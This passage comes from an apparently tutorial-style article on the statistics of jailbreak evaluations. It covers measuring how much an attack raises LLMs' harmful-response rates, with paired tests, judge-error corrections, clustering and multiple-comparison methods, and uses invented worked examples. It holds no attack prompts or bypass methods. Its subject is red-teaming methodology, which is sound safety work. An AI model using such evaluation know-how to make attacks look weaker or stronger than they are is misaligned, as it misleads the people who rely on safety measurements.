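If an attack raised the rate of harmful responses by about 20 percentage points on every model, its effect would be easy to detect, but the measured uplift would be nearly useless for ranking the models by susceptibility. With 400 prompts and a spread of 1 point in true uplift across models, most of the variation in measured uplift would be noise.

Even an unreliable ranking contains some information. Lord (1958), in *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores*, calculated how often judgments about individual students would be correct at different levels of reliability, and concluded that even very unreliable differences can be useful. If true uplifts and errors are normally distributed, the chance of putting two randomly chosen models in the right order is

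$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{r}}{\pi}$$

With 400 prompts, this chance is 92% for a spread of 10 points, 77% for 3 points and 62% for 1 point. A 62% chance is a weak basis for calling one model safer than another.

Reliability also depends on which models are tested. Krajcsi notes that a test may be less reliable among university students than among people of the same age generally, because the students are more alike. Similarly, a benchmark may reliably rank a mixture of weak and strong models but fail to separate the five most resistant. Adding a few very vulnerable models would raise the reliability coefficient without making any measurement more precise.

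Ranking models by uplift can also be less reliable than ranking them by the attacked rate. Permissive models may respond harmfully more often both with and without the attack, which would correlate the two rates. If each rate has a reliability of 0.9 across models, their variances are equal and their correlation is 0.8, the uplift has a reliability of only 0.5. But the attacked rate answers a different question, since it includes harmful responses that the model would have given without the attack.

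Using more prompts reduces the noise, and using better prompts might too. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023), Kucina, Wells and colleagues redesigned several psychological tasks to make people process the conflicting information, and obtained reliable individual differences with fewer than 100 trials per task. In a jailbreak test, a prompt that every model refuses in both arms doesn't help distinguish the models. Replacing such prompts could make a ranking more precise, but the uplift would then apply to a different population of requests.

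None of this protects against a judge that consistently misses harmful responses written in one model's style, because that model will get the same wrong rank on every rerun.

### Adjusting for the baseline instead of subtracting it

Cronbach and Furby preferred to predict the final score from the initial score and study the residual. They saw little reason to fix the weight on the initial score at one, as subtraction does. For language models, this means asking whether a model responds harmfully under attack more often than its baseline would predict. This question is appealing because a high baseline limits how large a model's uplift can be.

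With harmful-or-safe labels, regressing the attacked label on the baseline label compares prompts that had a safe baseline response with those that had a harmful one. In the 100-prompt table at the start, the attacked response was harmful for 31% of the prompts with a safe baseline and 75% of those with a harmful baseline. The slope is the difference between these two rates, 0.44.

Judge errors in the baseline arm flatten this slope. In the 400-prompt example, the true shares are 16% and 90%, but the shares calculated from the judge's labels are 23% and 39%. The slope falls from 0.74 to 0.17 because the baseline labels have a reliability of only 0.23. The adjustment then removes too little of the difference between a permissive model and a strict one.

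Here is what the same judge would report for two invented models when the attack has no effect on any response:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful in both arms | 5% | 30% |
| Measured uplift | 0 | 0 |
| Judged harmful under attack, after a baseline judged safe | 11% | 15% |
| Judged harmful under attack, after a baseline judged harmful | 33% | 69% |

The uplift correctly shows no effect for either model. The adjusted comparison makes Model B look more susceptible whichever baseline label we choose, but only because more of its responses were harmful to begin with. Even a perfect judge wouldn't always prevent this, because one baseline response is a noisy measure of how often the model would answer a request.

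Simulations by Overall gave a similar result. When groups already differed at baseline, simple differences gave suitably conservative tests of whether a treatment had changed the gap between them. Regression adjustment and percentage-change scores both produced too many false positives. Cronbach and Furby called their own, more elaborate adjustment for such groups no more than a palliative. Language models are groups of this kind because their baseline rates are not randomly assigned.

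Regression is more useful when a tester randomly divides prompts between two attacks on the same model. The two groups then have the same expected baseline, and subtracting each prompt's baseline label can add more noise than it removes. With the variances from the 400-prompt example, each difference has a variance of 0.267, compared with 0.188 for the attacked label alone and 0.184 after regression adjustment. Subtraction reduces the variance only if the correlation between baseline and attacked labels exceeds σ₀/(2σ₁), which is 0.40 here. The actual correlation is 0.13. A tester who can run both attacks on every prompt can compare the attacked labels directly, because the shared baseline cancels.

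## Testing whether the attack changed anything

An average uplift can be precise even when the individual difference scores are unreliable, but a tester still has to check whether it is larger than chance alone would produce. Quinn McNemar (1947), in *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*, introduced the usual test for paired yes-or-no labels. (The same McNemar later joined the dispute over gain scores.)

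### Why only the flips count

Prompts whose label did not change add equally to both arms, so they can't show whether the attack raised or lowered the harmful rate. If the attack leaves the average rate unchanged, an upward flip is as likely as a downward one. McNemar's test measures how far the split between *b* and *c* is from even.

In *b* + *c* fair tosses, the expected number of upward flips is (*b* + *c*)/2, with a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*)/2. The actual number differs from the expected one by (*b* − *c*)/2. Dividing this by the standard deviation and squaring the result gives the test statistic:

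$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

The usual threshold for significance is 3.84, which the statistic exceeds about 5% of the time if the attack has no average effect. The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no average effect.

In the 400-prompt example, a perfect judge would count 62 upward flips and 2 downward ones, for a statistic of 60²/64, or about 56. The noisy judge would count about 78 and 33, for a statistic of about 18. Both statistics are far above 3.84, so the tester would reach the same conclusion with either judge, though the noisy judge's counts would be much weaker evidence for it.

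The totals for each arm aren't enough to run the test. In the earlier Vicuna-7B example, four upward flips and no downward ones would give a statistic of 4.0, but 16 upward and 12 downward would give only 0.6. In the second case, the attack could still have changed many responses, but the test wouldn't detect this because it checks only for a change in the average.

A large statistic can come with a small uplift. If 20 prompts flip upward and 5 flip downward, the statistic is 9 whether the tester used 100 prompts or 10,000, but the uplift is 15 percentage points with 100 prompts and 0.15 with 10,000.

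#### When there are few flips

A well-defended model may produce only a handful of flips, too few for the 3.84 threshold to be accurate. The *exact* version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, illustrate it with 21 children who had their airways tested before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven children developed a sign of lung complications and one lost it, so *b* is 7 and *c* is 1. The four main versions of the test give quite different answers:

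| Version | Calculation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6²/8 = 4.5 | 0.034 |
| Continuity-corrected | (6 − 1)²/8 = 3.1 | 0.077 |
| Exact | 2 × 9/256 | 0.070 |
| Mid-*p* | 2 × 9/256 − 8/256 | 0.039 |

The exact version takes the chance of one tail or none in eight tosses, which is 9/256, and doubles it to cover both directions. The mid-*p* version then subtracts the probability of the observed split, 8/256.

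Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-*p* version of the exact test for any sample size. They advise against the exact test itself, which is traditionally recommended for small samples because its false positive rate can't exceed 5%. Its rate is usually so far below 5% that it misses real effects. Across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, the false positive rate averaged 2.0% for the exact test, 3.5% for the mid-*p* version and 4.3% for the standard test. The mid-*p* version's rate never went above 5%, and the standard test's never went above 5.4%. With only five flips, all upward, the exact *p*-value is 0.063 and the mid-*p* value is 0.031.

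The choice of test matters less in larger samples. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tried five paired tests on simulated sets of 500 questions, and all had false positive rates within 1.1 points of 5%. But the choice can still determine whether a borderline result is significant. For two models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, the standard test gave a *p*-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054.

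### An interval for the uplift

A confidence interval is more informative than a *p*-value because it shows how large the uplift might be. The simplest 95% interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\,b+c-(b-c)^2/n\,}}{n}$$

In the 400-prompt example, the interval runs from 6.2 to 16.3 percentage points with the noisy judge and from 11.4 to 18.6 with a perfect one.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. With the noisy judge, it is centred on 11.25 points instead of the true 15. It still includes 15 here, but more prompts would narrow it around the wrong value. With 2,000 prompts, it would typically run from 9.0 to 13.5 and exclude 15.

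*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Bonett-Price interval for small samples. This method adds one to both *b* and *c* and two to *n* before applying the same formula. For the 21 children, it gives an interval of 1 to 51 points instead of 5 to 52. Arawjo warns against another popular method, the *bootstrap*, which recalculates the difference on many random resamples of the data. In simulations with paired labels, the simplest bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. The Bonett-Price intervals contained it at least 96% of the time on average at every sample size.

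A confidence interval and a test can disagree about a borderline result if they use different approximations. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) gives intervals designed to match the exact test.

### Equal judge errors weaken the test

Judge errors that are equally common in both arms don't create an average uplift. If the attack has no average effect, these errors add equally to *b* and *c* on average, so the test still gives a false positive about 5% of the time, even if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both responses to a prompt. Correlated mistakes change the number of false flips but not the balance between the two directions. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on scores from noisy but unbiased judges also kept their false positive rate near 5%.

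The judge's errors make a real effect harder to detect in two ways. In the 400-prompt example, Youden's J is 0.75, so the expected gap between *b* and *c* shrinks from 60 to 45. This alone would cut the statistic from 56 to 32. The errors also raise the total number of flips from 64 to 112, which cuts the statistic further, to 18.

We can express the loss as a number of prompts. Kotawala gives a standard formula for the sample size that detects a difference of δ with 80% power:

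$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ²<sub>D</sub> is the variance of the difference scores. With the figures from the example, a tester would need about 48 prompts with a perfect judge and 166 with the noisy one.

The loss of power is more serious when the uplift is small. Suppose 5% of prompts truly get harmful responses with or without the attack, and another 5% get them only with it. With 400 prompts, the test would almost always detect this effect using a perfect judge, but only about 37% of the time using the noisy one. A non-significant result from a noisy judge is therefore weak evidence that a model resists an attack.

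### Unequal errors can make a useless attack look effective

Suppose that all 400 prompts get safe responses in both arms, but the judge's false positive rate is 0.05 in the baseline arm and 0.15 under attack. The expected number of upward flips is 400 × 0.95 × 0.15 = 57, and of downward flips, 400 × 0.05 × 0.85 = 17. The statistic is 40²/74, or 21.6, with a *p*-value of about 0.000003. The attack produced no unsafe responses, yet the evidence for an effect looks stronger than in the earlier example, where the effect was real.

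Using more prompts makes this worse. The table gives the approximate chance that McNemar's test finds a significant difference when every response is safe and the baseline false positive rate is 0.05:

| False positive rate under attack | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.07 | 9% | 22% | 76% |
| 0.10 | 27% | 76% | over 99% |
| 0.15 | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |

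Even a 2-point rise, which would be very hard to find with a normal amount of human labelling, usually produces a false positive with 2,000 prompts. The test correctly detects a difference in the labels, but the difference comes from the judge.

High agreement between the judge and people doesn't prevent false positives. Arawjo simulated biased judges and measured agreement on harmful-or-safe labels with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. At a kappa of 0.81, which researchers often describe as "almost perfect", the false positive rate was still about 37%. For scores from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. Random noise can hide a judge's bias just as it hides a real effect, so a more consistent judge's bias may be easier to mistake for a real effect.

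Unequal errors can also hide a real effect. In another of Arawjo's simulations, a developer adds instructions that make a writing tool's feedback plainer and shorter, raising its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge favours long answers, so the measured difference on 60 paired items is −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. The judge's agreement with human scores was 0.83, so a routine validation would not have caught this bias. The same kind of bias could hide the effect of a jailbreak that makes harmful answers shorter or less fluent.

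Arawjo concludes that researchers should never rely on tests of uncorrected judge scores. This is stricter than mathematically necessary, because McNemar's test remains valid when the judge's error rates are equal across arms. But testers can't know that the rates are equal without human labels from both arms, and they could also use those labels to correct the average uplift.

If neither the judge's false positive rate nor its sensitivity rises by more than *g* points under attack, a useless attack can't have an expected uplift above *g*. The tester can therefore allow for unequal error by checking whether the whole confidence interval lies above *g* instead of above zero. In the 400-prompt example, the interval starts at 6.2 points, so the conclusion would hold even if both rates rose by as much as 6 points.

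The hard part is showing that the rise is no larger than that. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) derives a related limit for tests of whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold. Even with unlimited judge labels, the test's power depends on how precisely the human-labelled set measures the judge's true and false positive rates.

### Tests for severity levels

With more than two severity levels, a tester can compare the full distribution of scores in the two arms. The *Stuart-Maxwell test*, which Alan Stuart proposed in 1955 and Albert Maxwell developed in 1970, extends McNemar's test to this case by testing whether each level is as common in one arm as in the other.

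Here are invented results for two attacks on the same 200 prompts. The rows show the baseline response:

| Baseline | Attack A: refusal | Attack A: partial | Attack A: full | Attack B: refusal | Attack B: partial | Attack B: full | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | 100 | 18 | 12 | 120 | 5 | 5 | 130 |
| **Partial compliance** | 8 | 22 | 10 | 17 | 6 | 17 | 40 |
| **Full compliance** | 4 | 6 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
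| **Total** | 112 | 46 | 42 | 142 | 16 | 42 | 200 |

Attack A mostly moves responses towards compliance. Attack B turns about as many partial responses into refusals as into full compliance. Each attack raises the number of fully compliant responses from 30 to 42.

For three levels, the Stuart-Maxwell statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{m_{23}d_1^2+m_{13}d_2^2+m_{12}d_3^2}{2\,(m_{12}m_{13}+m_{12}m_{23}+m_{13}m_{23})}$$

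where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the change in the total at level *i*, and *m*<sub>ij</sub> is the average of the number of prompts that moved from level *i* to *j* and the number that moved from *j* to *i*. For attack A, the totals changed by −18, +6 and +12. The average number of moves was 13 between refusal and partial compliance, (18 + 8)/2, and 8 for each of the other two pairs of levels. The statistic is 4,752/544, or 8.7, and the 5% threshold for three levels is 5.99.

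Vasant Bhapkar proposed a close relative in 1966. It estimates the variance without assuming that the two distributions are equal, and its statistic is

$$\chi^2_B=\frac{\chi^2}{1-\chi^2/n}$$

For attack A, this gives 9.1. Bhapkar's statistic is always at least as large as Stuart and Maxwell's, which gives it slightly more power but makes false positives more likely in small samples. With large samples and modest effects, the two statistics are nearly identical.

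A third option, the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, uses the order of the levels. It drops the prompts whose score did not change, ranks the others by the size of the change, and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. Under attack A, scores rose by one level on 28 prompts and by two on 12, and fell by one on 14 and by two on 4. The ranks add up to 1,208 for the increases and 503 for the decreases.

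The tests give these *p*-values:

| Test | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar, full compliance against the rest | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Stuart-Maxwell | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Bhapkar | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.004 | 1.000 |

The Wilcoxon test gives the strongest result for attack A, where most changes go in one direction, but detects no effect for attack B. Under attack B, increases and decreases in severity cancel out, so mean severity doesn't change even though 12 more responses fully comply. The test also treats all one-level changes as equal.

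The Stuart-Maxwell and Bhapkar tests detect both attacks but ignore the order of the levels. If the arms were swapped, so that attack A made the model safer, the *p*-values would not change. The tests also can't detect changes that leave the total at each level the same, such as 20 prompts moving from refusal to full compliance while 20 others do the reverse.

If full compliance is what matters, McNemar's test at that cut-off is a direct way to check whether the attack changed how often the model fully complied, provided the tester chose the cut-off before seeing the results. For attack A, counting partial compliance as harmful too would lower the *p*-value from 0.034 to 0.005, so a tester who tried both cut-offs could report only the lower *p*-value.

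#### Ordinal mixed models

An *ordinal mixed model* estimates how much an attack changes the odds of a higher severity level, while giving each prompt its own baseline. Unlike the simpler tests, it can analyse several attacks, harm categories and repeated responses together. *Judging the Judges* (2026) fits the two-label version to study judges' accuracy, with 400 comparisons under each of five judging strategies, and also reports McNemar tests.

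The extra flexibility requires more assumptions. The usual ordinal model assumes that an attack multiplies the odds of crossing every severity cut-off by the same amount. Attack B lowers the odds of at least partial compliance but raises the odds of full compliance, so the two changes would tend to cancel out in a single estimate. A tester would have to let the effect differ between cut-offs to detect both changes.

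#### Judge errors across several levels

If the judge confuses severity levels at the same rates in both arms, equal true distributions still produce equal expected distributions of labels. The Stuart-Maxwell and Bhapkar tests therefore remain valid in large samples but, like McNemar's test, lose power. If the rates differ, all three tests can give false positives. *Matched-Pair Studies with Misclassified Ordinal Data* (Lee, 2011) gives a version that adjusts for misclassification between neighbouring levels. That version is a reasonable starting point for a judge that often confuses a 3 with a 4, but it wouldn't cover one that mistakes a fluent refusal for full compliance.

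### Several attacks on the same prompt

Testers often apply many attacks or rewordings to each base prompt, which gives them far more pairs than prompts. Pairs that share a base prompt aren't independent. If a model is close to answering a request, many versions of that request may succeed together. Reusing one baseline response also links the pairs. If the judge wrongly flags that response, every attacked version it labels safe becomes a false downward flip.

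Suppose a tester tries 20 versions of each of 10 base prompts. One prompt produces 18 upward flips, another produces 8, and neither produces any downward flips. Each of the other eight prompts produces one flip in each direction. The 200 pairs therefore include 34 upward and 8 downward flips. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 16.1 and a *p*-value of 0.00006, but nearly all the evidence comes from two prompts.

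Valerie Durkalski and colleagues published a clustered version of the test in 2003 that treats each group of related pairs as one unit. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses it to compare patients' answers with those of their relatives, because each patient-relative pair answered several questions. In a jailbreak test, let *b*<sub>k</sub> and *c*<sub>k</sub> be the upward and downward flips for base prompt *k*, and *n*<sub>k</sub> the number of attacked versions. The statistic is

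$$\chi^2_{\text{cl}}=\frac{\left[\sum_k (b_k-c_k)/n_k\right]^2}{\sum_k\left[(b_k-c_k)/n_k\right]^2}$$

The calculation for the example takes three steps:

1. Find the average difference for each base prompt: 18/20 = 0.9 for the first, 8/20 = 0.4 for the second, and 0 for the others.
2. Add these averages and square the total: 1.3² = 1.69.
3. Divide by the sum of their squares: 0.81 + 0.16 = 0.97.

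The result is 1.7, with a *p*-value of about 0.19. The attack clearly worked on one or two prompts, but the data don't show that it would raise the harmful rate across a wider population of requests.

This statistic can't exceed the number of base prompts, so with three base prompts it can't reach the usual threshold of 3.84, even if the tester tries a thousand versions of each prompt and all of them succeed. The threshold is also only approximate when there are few base prompts, which is still the case with ten.

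#### What clustering changed in two benchmarks

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used the clustered test to compare systems that screen prompts for harm. Each pair consisted of two systems' verdicts on the same prompt rather than a baseline and an attacked response, but the dependence is the same. One of the datasets applied more than 800 combinations of attack techniques to only ten harmful requests.

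They measured the dependence with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance. It was about 53 for that dataset, so more than 8,200 attacked prompts gave about as much information as 155 independent ones. For a dataset with 620 harmful base prompts and nine versions of each, the median design effect was only 1.8.

An approximate formula for the design effect is

$$1+(m-1)r$$

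where *m* is the number of pairs per cluster and *r* is the correlation between them. The two figures imply correlations of only about 0.06 and 0.10. A weak correlation is therefore enough to make most of the data redundant if each base prompt has hundreds of versions.

Waibl and colleagues compared every pair of the five jailbreak detection systems that caught the most attacks. They found all ten differences significant when they treated the prompts as independent, but only eight when they accounted for clustering. The other two differences were 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points.

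Clusters can also be broader than a base prompt. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, into its 14 subjects and compared each model in a top-ten ranking with the next. When the questions were treated as independent, four of the nine gaps were too small for a test of that size to detect with 80% power. Allowing for clustering by subject raised that number to six. For one pair, the estimated number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621, because the gap between the models came mostly from particular subjects.

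The number of undetectable gaps depended on how the questions were grouped. Splitting each subject in half left five of the nine gaps undetectable. Grouping by difficulty left all nine undetectable, although Kotawala measured difficulty from the same models' answers. In a jailbreak test, the obvious choice is to group by base prompt, but requests that share a harm category or template may be related too. A tester should choose the grouping before seeing which one preserves the result.

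### Testing many attacks and models

If a tester tries 20 attacks that have no effect and tests each separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 64%, assuming the tests are independent. *Judging the Judges* reports seven McNemar tests without correcting for this. By the same calculation, the chance of at least one false positive among them would be up to 30%.

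The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. *Holm's method* gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the significant results. It finds the largest *p*-value that meets its own threshold and counts that result and all those with smaller *p*-values as significant.

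Here are the thresholds for five invented attacks:

| Attack's *p*-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| **Significant results** | **1** | **3** | **4** |

Benjamini-Hochberg suits an engineer who wants a list of attacks to investigate and can tolerate a few false leads. Holm is safer for a public claim that a particular attack works.

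Attacks tested on the same base prompts tend to give correlated results, which makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. For sets of at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf method, which uses resampling to account for the correlation. For smaller sets, or when one of the two labels is very rare, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method, which refines Holm's method for comparing several conditions with one another.

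The number of tests to correct for isn't always obvious. On one dataset of plain harmful requests, Waibl and colleagues found that the leading screening system beat two others with *p*-values of about 0.002. Both values were below 0.005, the threshold for ten comparisons among the top five systems. Correcting for all 276 possible pairs would have lowered the threshold to about 0.0002, and neither result would have been significant. Kotawala recommends deciding which comparisons to correct for together before looking at any *p*-values.

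These corrections protect only against chance. The useless attack's result of 57 upward and 17 downward flips would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests, because its false uplift comes from the judge.

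## Correcting the average uplift for judge error

A tester can use human labels to remove an uplift that the judge created, which a stricter significance threshold can't do. If the tester knows how often the judge is wrong in each arm, they can use simple algebra to recover the true harmful rates from the measured ones.

### From flagged responses back to harmful ones

A judge flags the harmful responses it catches and the safe ones it gets wrong. Let θ be the true harmful rate in one arm, *s* the judge's sensitivity and *f* its false positive rate. The expected share of flagged responses is

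$$p=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use the same equation for attack success rates. In the 400-prompt example, 20% of attacked responses are harmful, *s* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.10, so the judge flags 0.85 × 20% + 0.10 × 80% = 25% of attacked responses. It flags 13.75% of baseline responses, although only 5% are harmful.

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

This is the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, whose paper *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.75 here. The formula gives (25 − 10)/0.75 = 20% for the attacked arm and (13.75 − 10)/0.75 = 5% for the baseline.

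If *s* and *f* are the same in both arms, *f* cancels when we subtract one arm from the other, which leaves

$$\Delta=\frac{p_1-p_0}{J}$$

The measured uplift of 11.25 points divided by 0.75 is the true 15.

The judge overstates both rates but understates the uplift. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The error changes sign at *f*/(*f* + 1 − *s*), which is 40% for this judge. Both arms' true rates are below 40%, but the baseline is further below, so the judge overstates it by 8.75 points and the attacked arm by only 5.

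Dividing by J doesn't make the evidence stronger. The standard error grows in proportion to the uplift, from 2.6 points to 3.4, so the uplift is still about 4.4 standard errors from zero. Dividing by a single positive number also can't change the sign of an uplift or the order of several attacks. Nguyen and colleagues' keyword matcher gave the translation attack an average success rate of 96% across three models, the highest of eight attacks, while their Qwen3 judge gave it 2.7%, the lowest. Correcting the keyword matcher's results with a single J would still rank the translation attack first.

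### When each arm needs its own error rates

Now suppose the judge finds attacked responses harder to grade, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a false positive rate of 0.25. It flags 35% of them, for a measured uplift of 21.25 points. The result depends on which error rates the tester uses:

- **Baseline error rates for both arms:** 21.25/0.75, or about 28 points.
- **Error rates from both arms' labels pooled together:** about 35 points, because the pooled J is only 0.60.
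- **Separate error rates for each arm:** (35 − 25)/0.50 = 20% under attack and 5% at baseline, for the correct 15 points.

With either shared calibration, the corrected uplift is further from the truth than the raw one. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) therefore tells epidemiologists who compare two groups to apply the formula within each group. It allows one set of error rates for both groups only when the researcher assumes the rates don't differ.

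If the tester uses the baseline error rates for both arms, the error in the corrected uplift is

$$\frac{\theta_1(s_1-s_0)+(1-\theta_1)(f_1-f_0)}{J_0}$$

where the subscripts 1 and 0 mark the attacked and baseline arms. Most responses in a typical test are safe, so a change in the false positive rate usually matters more than a change in sensitivity. With a true attacked rate of 20%, a 10-point rise in false positives adds 8 points to the numerator, and a 10-point fall in sensitivity removes only 2. Dividing by J then enlarges whatever is left.

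### Why multiplying by precision isn't enough

To estimate sensitivity, people have to read many responses that the judge passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao both recommend instead multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which requires people to label only flagged responses. In the 400-prompt example, precision under attack is 68%, so the corrected rate is 25% × 0.68 = 17%.

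The true rate is 20%. Multiplying by precision removes the safe responses that the judge flagged, but it doesn't add the harmful ones it missed. The product is always *s*θ, the true rate multiplied by the judge's sensitivity, so it understates the true rate.

How much this matters depends on the judge. On Gao's 596 responses, the shortcut gives 44% for the HarmBench classifier, close to the 45% that the human majority called harmful. For Qwen2.5-3B, which missed nearly all the harmful responses, it gives less than 3%. Gao acknowledges that a precision correction does not fix low recall. Schwinn and colleagues had human labels only for flagged responses, so their corrected success rates are best read as lower bounds.

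A paired test also needs a separate precision for each arm. In the example, baseline precision is 31%, which gives a corrected baseline rate of 4.25% and an uplift of 12.75 points, somewhat closer to the true uplift than the raw 11.25. Applying the attacked arm's 68% precision to the whole uplift gives 7.7 points, which is further from the true uplift than the raw figure. Using a precision measured on another dataset is no safer, because precision changes with how common harmful responses are.

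Applying the shortcut separately in each arm does prevent one serious mistake, which is reporting an uplift when every response is safe. In that case, precision is zero in both arms, so the corrected uplift is zero no matter how many responses the judge flags.

When an attack makes many tries, the judge may flag several responses to the same prompt. About 22% of the flagged responses in Schwinn and colleagues' data were truly harmful. If that rate applied independently to each flagged response, a prompt with one would have a 22% chance of a real jailbreak, and a prompt with ten would have a 92% chance. Multiplying the share of successful prompts by 0.22 would ignore this difference. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first. This should help, but less than the calculation above suggests if the judge repeats the same mistake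 on a prompt.

### Adding the average gap between people and the judge

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average score over all the data and adds the mean of the human score minus the judge score in a labelled sample. Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation for averages and call it the *difference estimator*.

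For a paired test, the natural unit is the prompt. If $\hat D_i$ is the judge's difference score for prompt *i* and $D_i$ is the human one, the corrected uplift is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}}\hat D_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}}(D_i-\hat D_i)$$

Here is how it would work in the 400-prompt example:

1. Choose 100 of the 400 prompts at random.
2. Have people label both responses to each of the 100 prompts, without seeing the arm or the judge's verdict.
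3. Calculate the uplift on those 100 prompts from each set of labels. Suppose it is 16 points from the human labels and 12 from the judge's, a gap of 4.
4. Add the gap to the judge's uplift on all 400 prompts: 11.25 + 4 = 15.25 points.

This works even if the judge's error rates differ between the arms. If the judge wrongly flags more attacked responses, it will, on average, also do so in the labelled sample, and the gap will be negative. The method also works for severity scores, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula above applies only to yes-or-no labels.

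The labelled prompts must be a random sample, though. Suppose the tester has people check only the 78 upward flips, the obvious choice for an engineer. About 60% of those flips are real, so the human labels average 0.60, the judge's average 1, and the gap is −40 points. Adding that to 11.25 gives an estimated uplift of about −28 points.

Random sampling also protects against judge error rates that vary within an arm. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that prevalence estimates had little bias when the validation data were a simple random sample of the target population, even if error rates varied between subgroups. A tester who samples at random within each arm therefore doesn't need a separate correction for each harm category to get the overall average right.

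#### Using labels from somewhere else

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator because it can still work when the calibration set has a different mix of harmful and harmless responses from the test set. Suppose the tester borrows a calibration set in which 45% of responses are harmful. The example's judge would flag 43.75% of that set, which is 1.25 points too few. Adding 1.25 points to the attacked arm's 25% gives 26.25% instead of the correct 20%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 20%.

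That advantage holds only if the judge's verdict depends on whether the response is harmful, and not on its style, its language or the model that wrote it. Attacks often change those things. I would trust borrowed error rates for a paired jailbreak test only after checking them against labelled responses from each arm, and those are some of the same labels the tester would need to estimate the error rates directly.

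### How precise the corrected uplift is

Prediction-powered inference always gives the judge's average full weight. A later version called PPI++ uses a weight λ, which it chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible:

$$\hat\Delta=\bar D_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\left(\bar{\hat D}_{\text{all}}-\bar{\hat D}_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge and uses only the human labels.

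The table compares the methods when people label both responses to 100 of the 400 prompts. The last column uses the judge whose error rates were worse under attack. All figures are in percentage points, and the standard errors are large-sample approximations.

| Method | Expected uplift, equal errors | Standard error, equal errors | Expected uplift, unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 11.25 | 2.6 | 21.25 |
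| Human labels alone (100 prompts) | 15 | 3.7 | 15 |
| Rogan-Gladen, pooled calibration | 15 | 3.6 | 35 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | 15 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 15 | 4.3 | 15 |
| PPI++ | 15 | 3.3 | 15 |

Two of the corrections that remain accurate with unequal errors are less precise than using the human labels alone. For prediction-powered inference, this is because the gap between the human and judge differences has a variance of 0.198, while the human differences have a variance of only 0.138. The judge's noise adds more variance to the estimate than its 300 extra prompts remove. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight of about 0.39.

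This order agrees with the theory. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when both use a random calibration sample. It also shows that for a single yes-or-no rate, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be.

A paired difference has three possible values, so PPI++ can leave some information unused. Chen and colleagues take a more general approach, predicting the human label from the judge's as well as possible. For a paired test, the tester can sort all 400 prompts into the four cells of the judge's table, find the average human difference in each cell, and weight those averages by the number of prompts in the cell. This would lower the standard error from 3.3 points to about 3.1. The gain is small, and only about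 five of the labelled prompts would fall in the cell for "harmful in both arms", so the method is probably not worth using with 100 labels.

#### How many human labels a judge can replace

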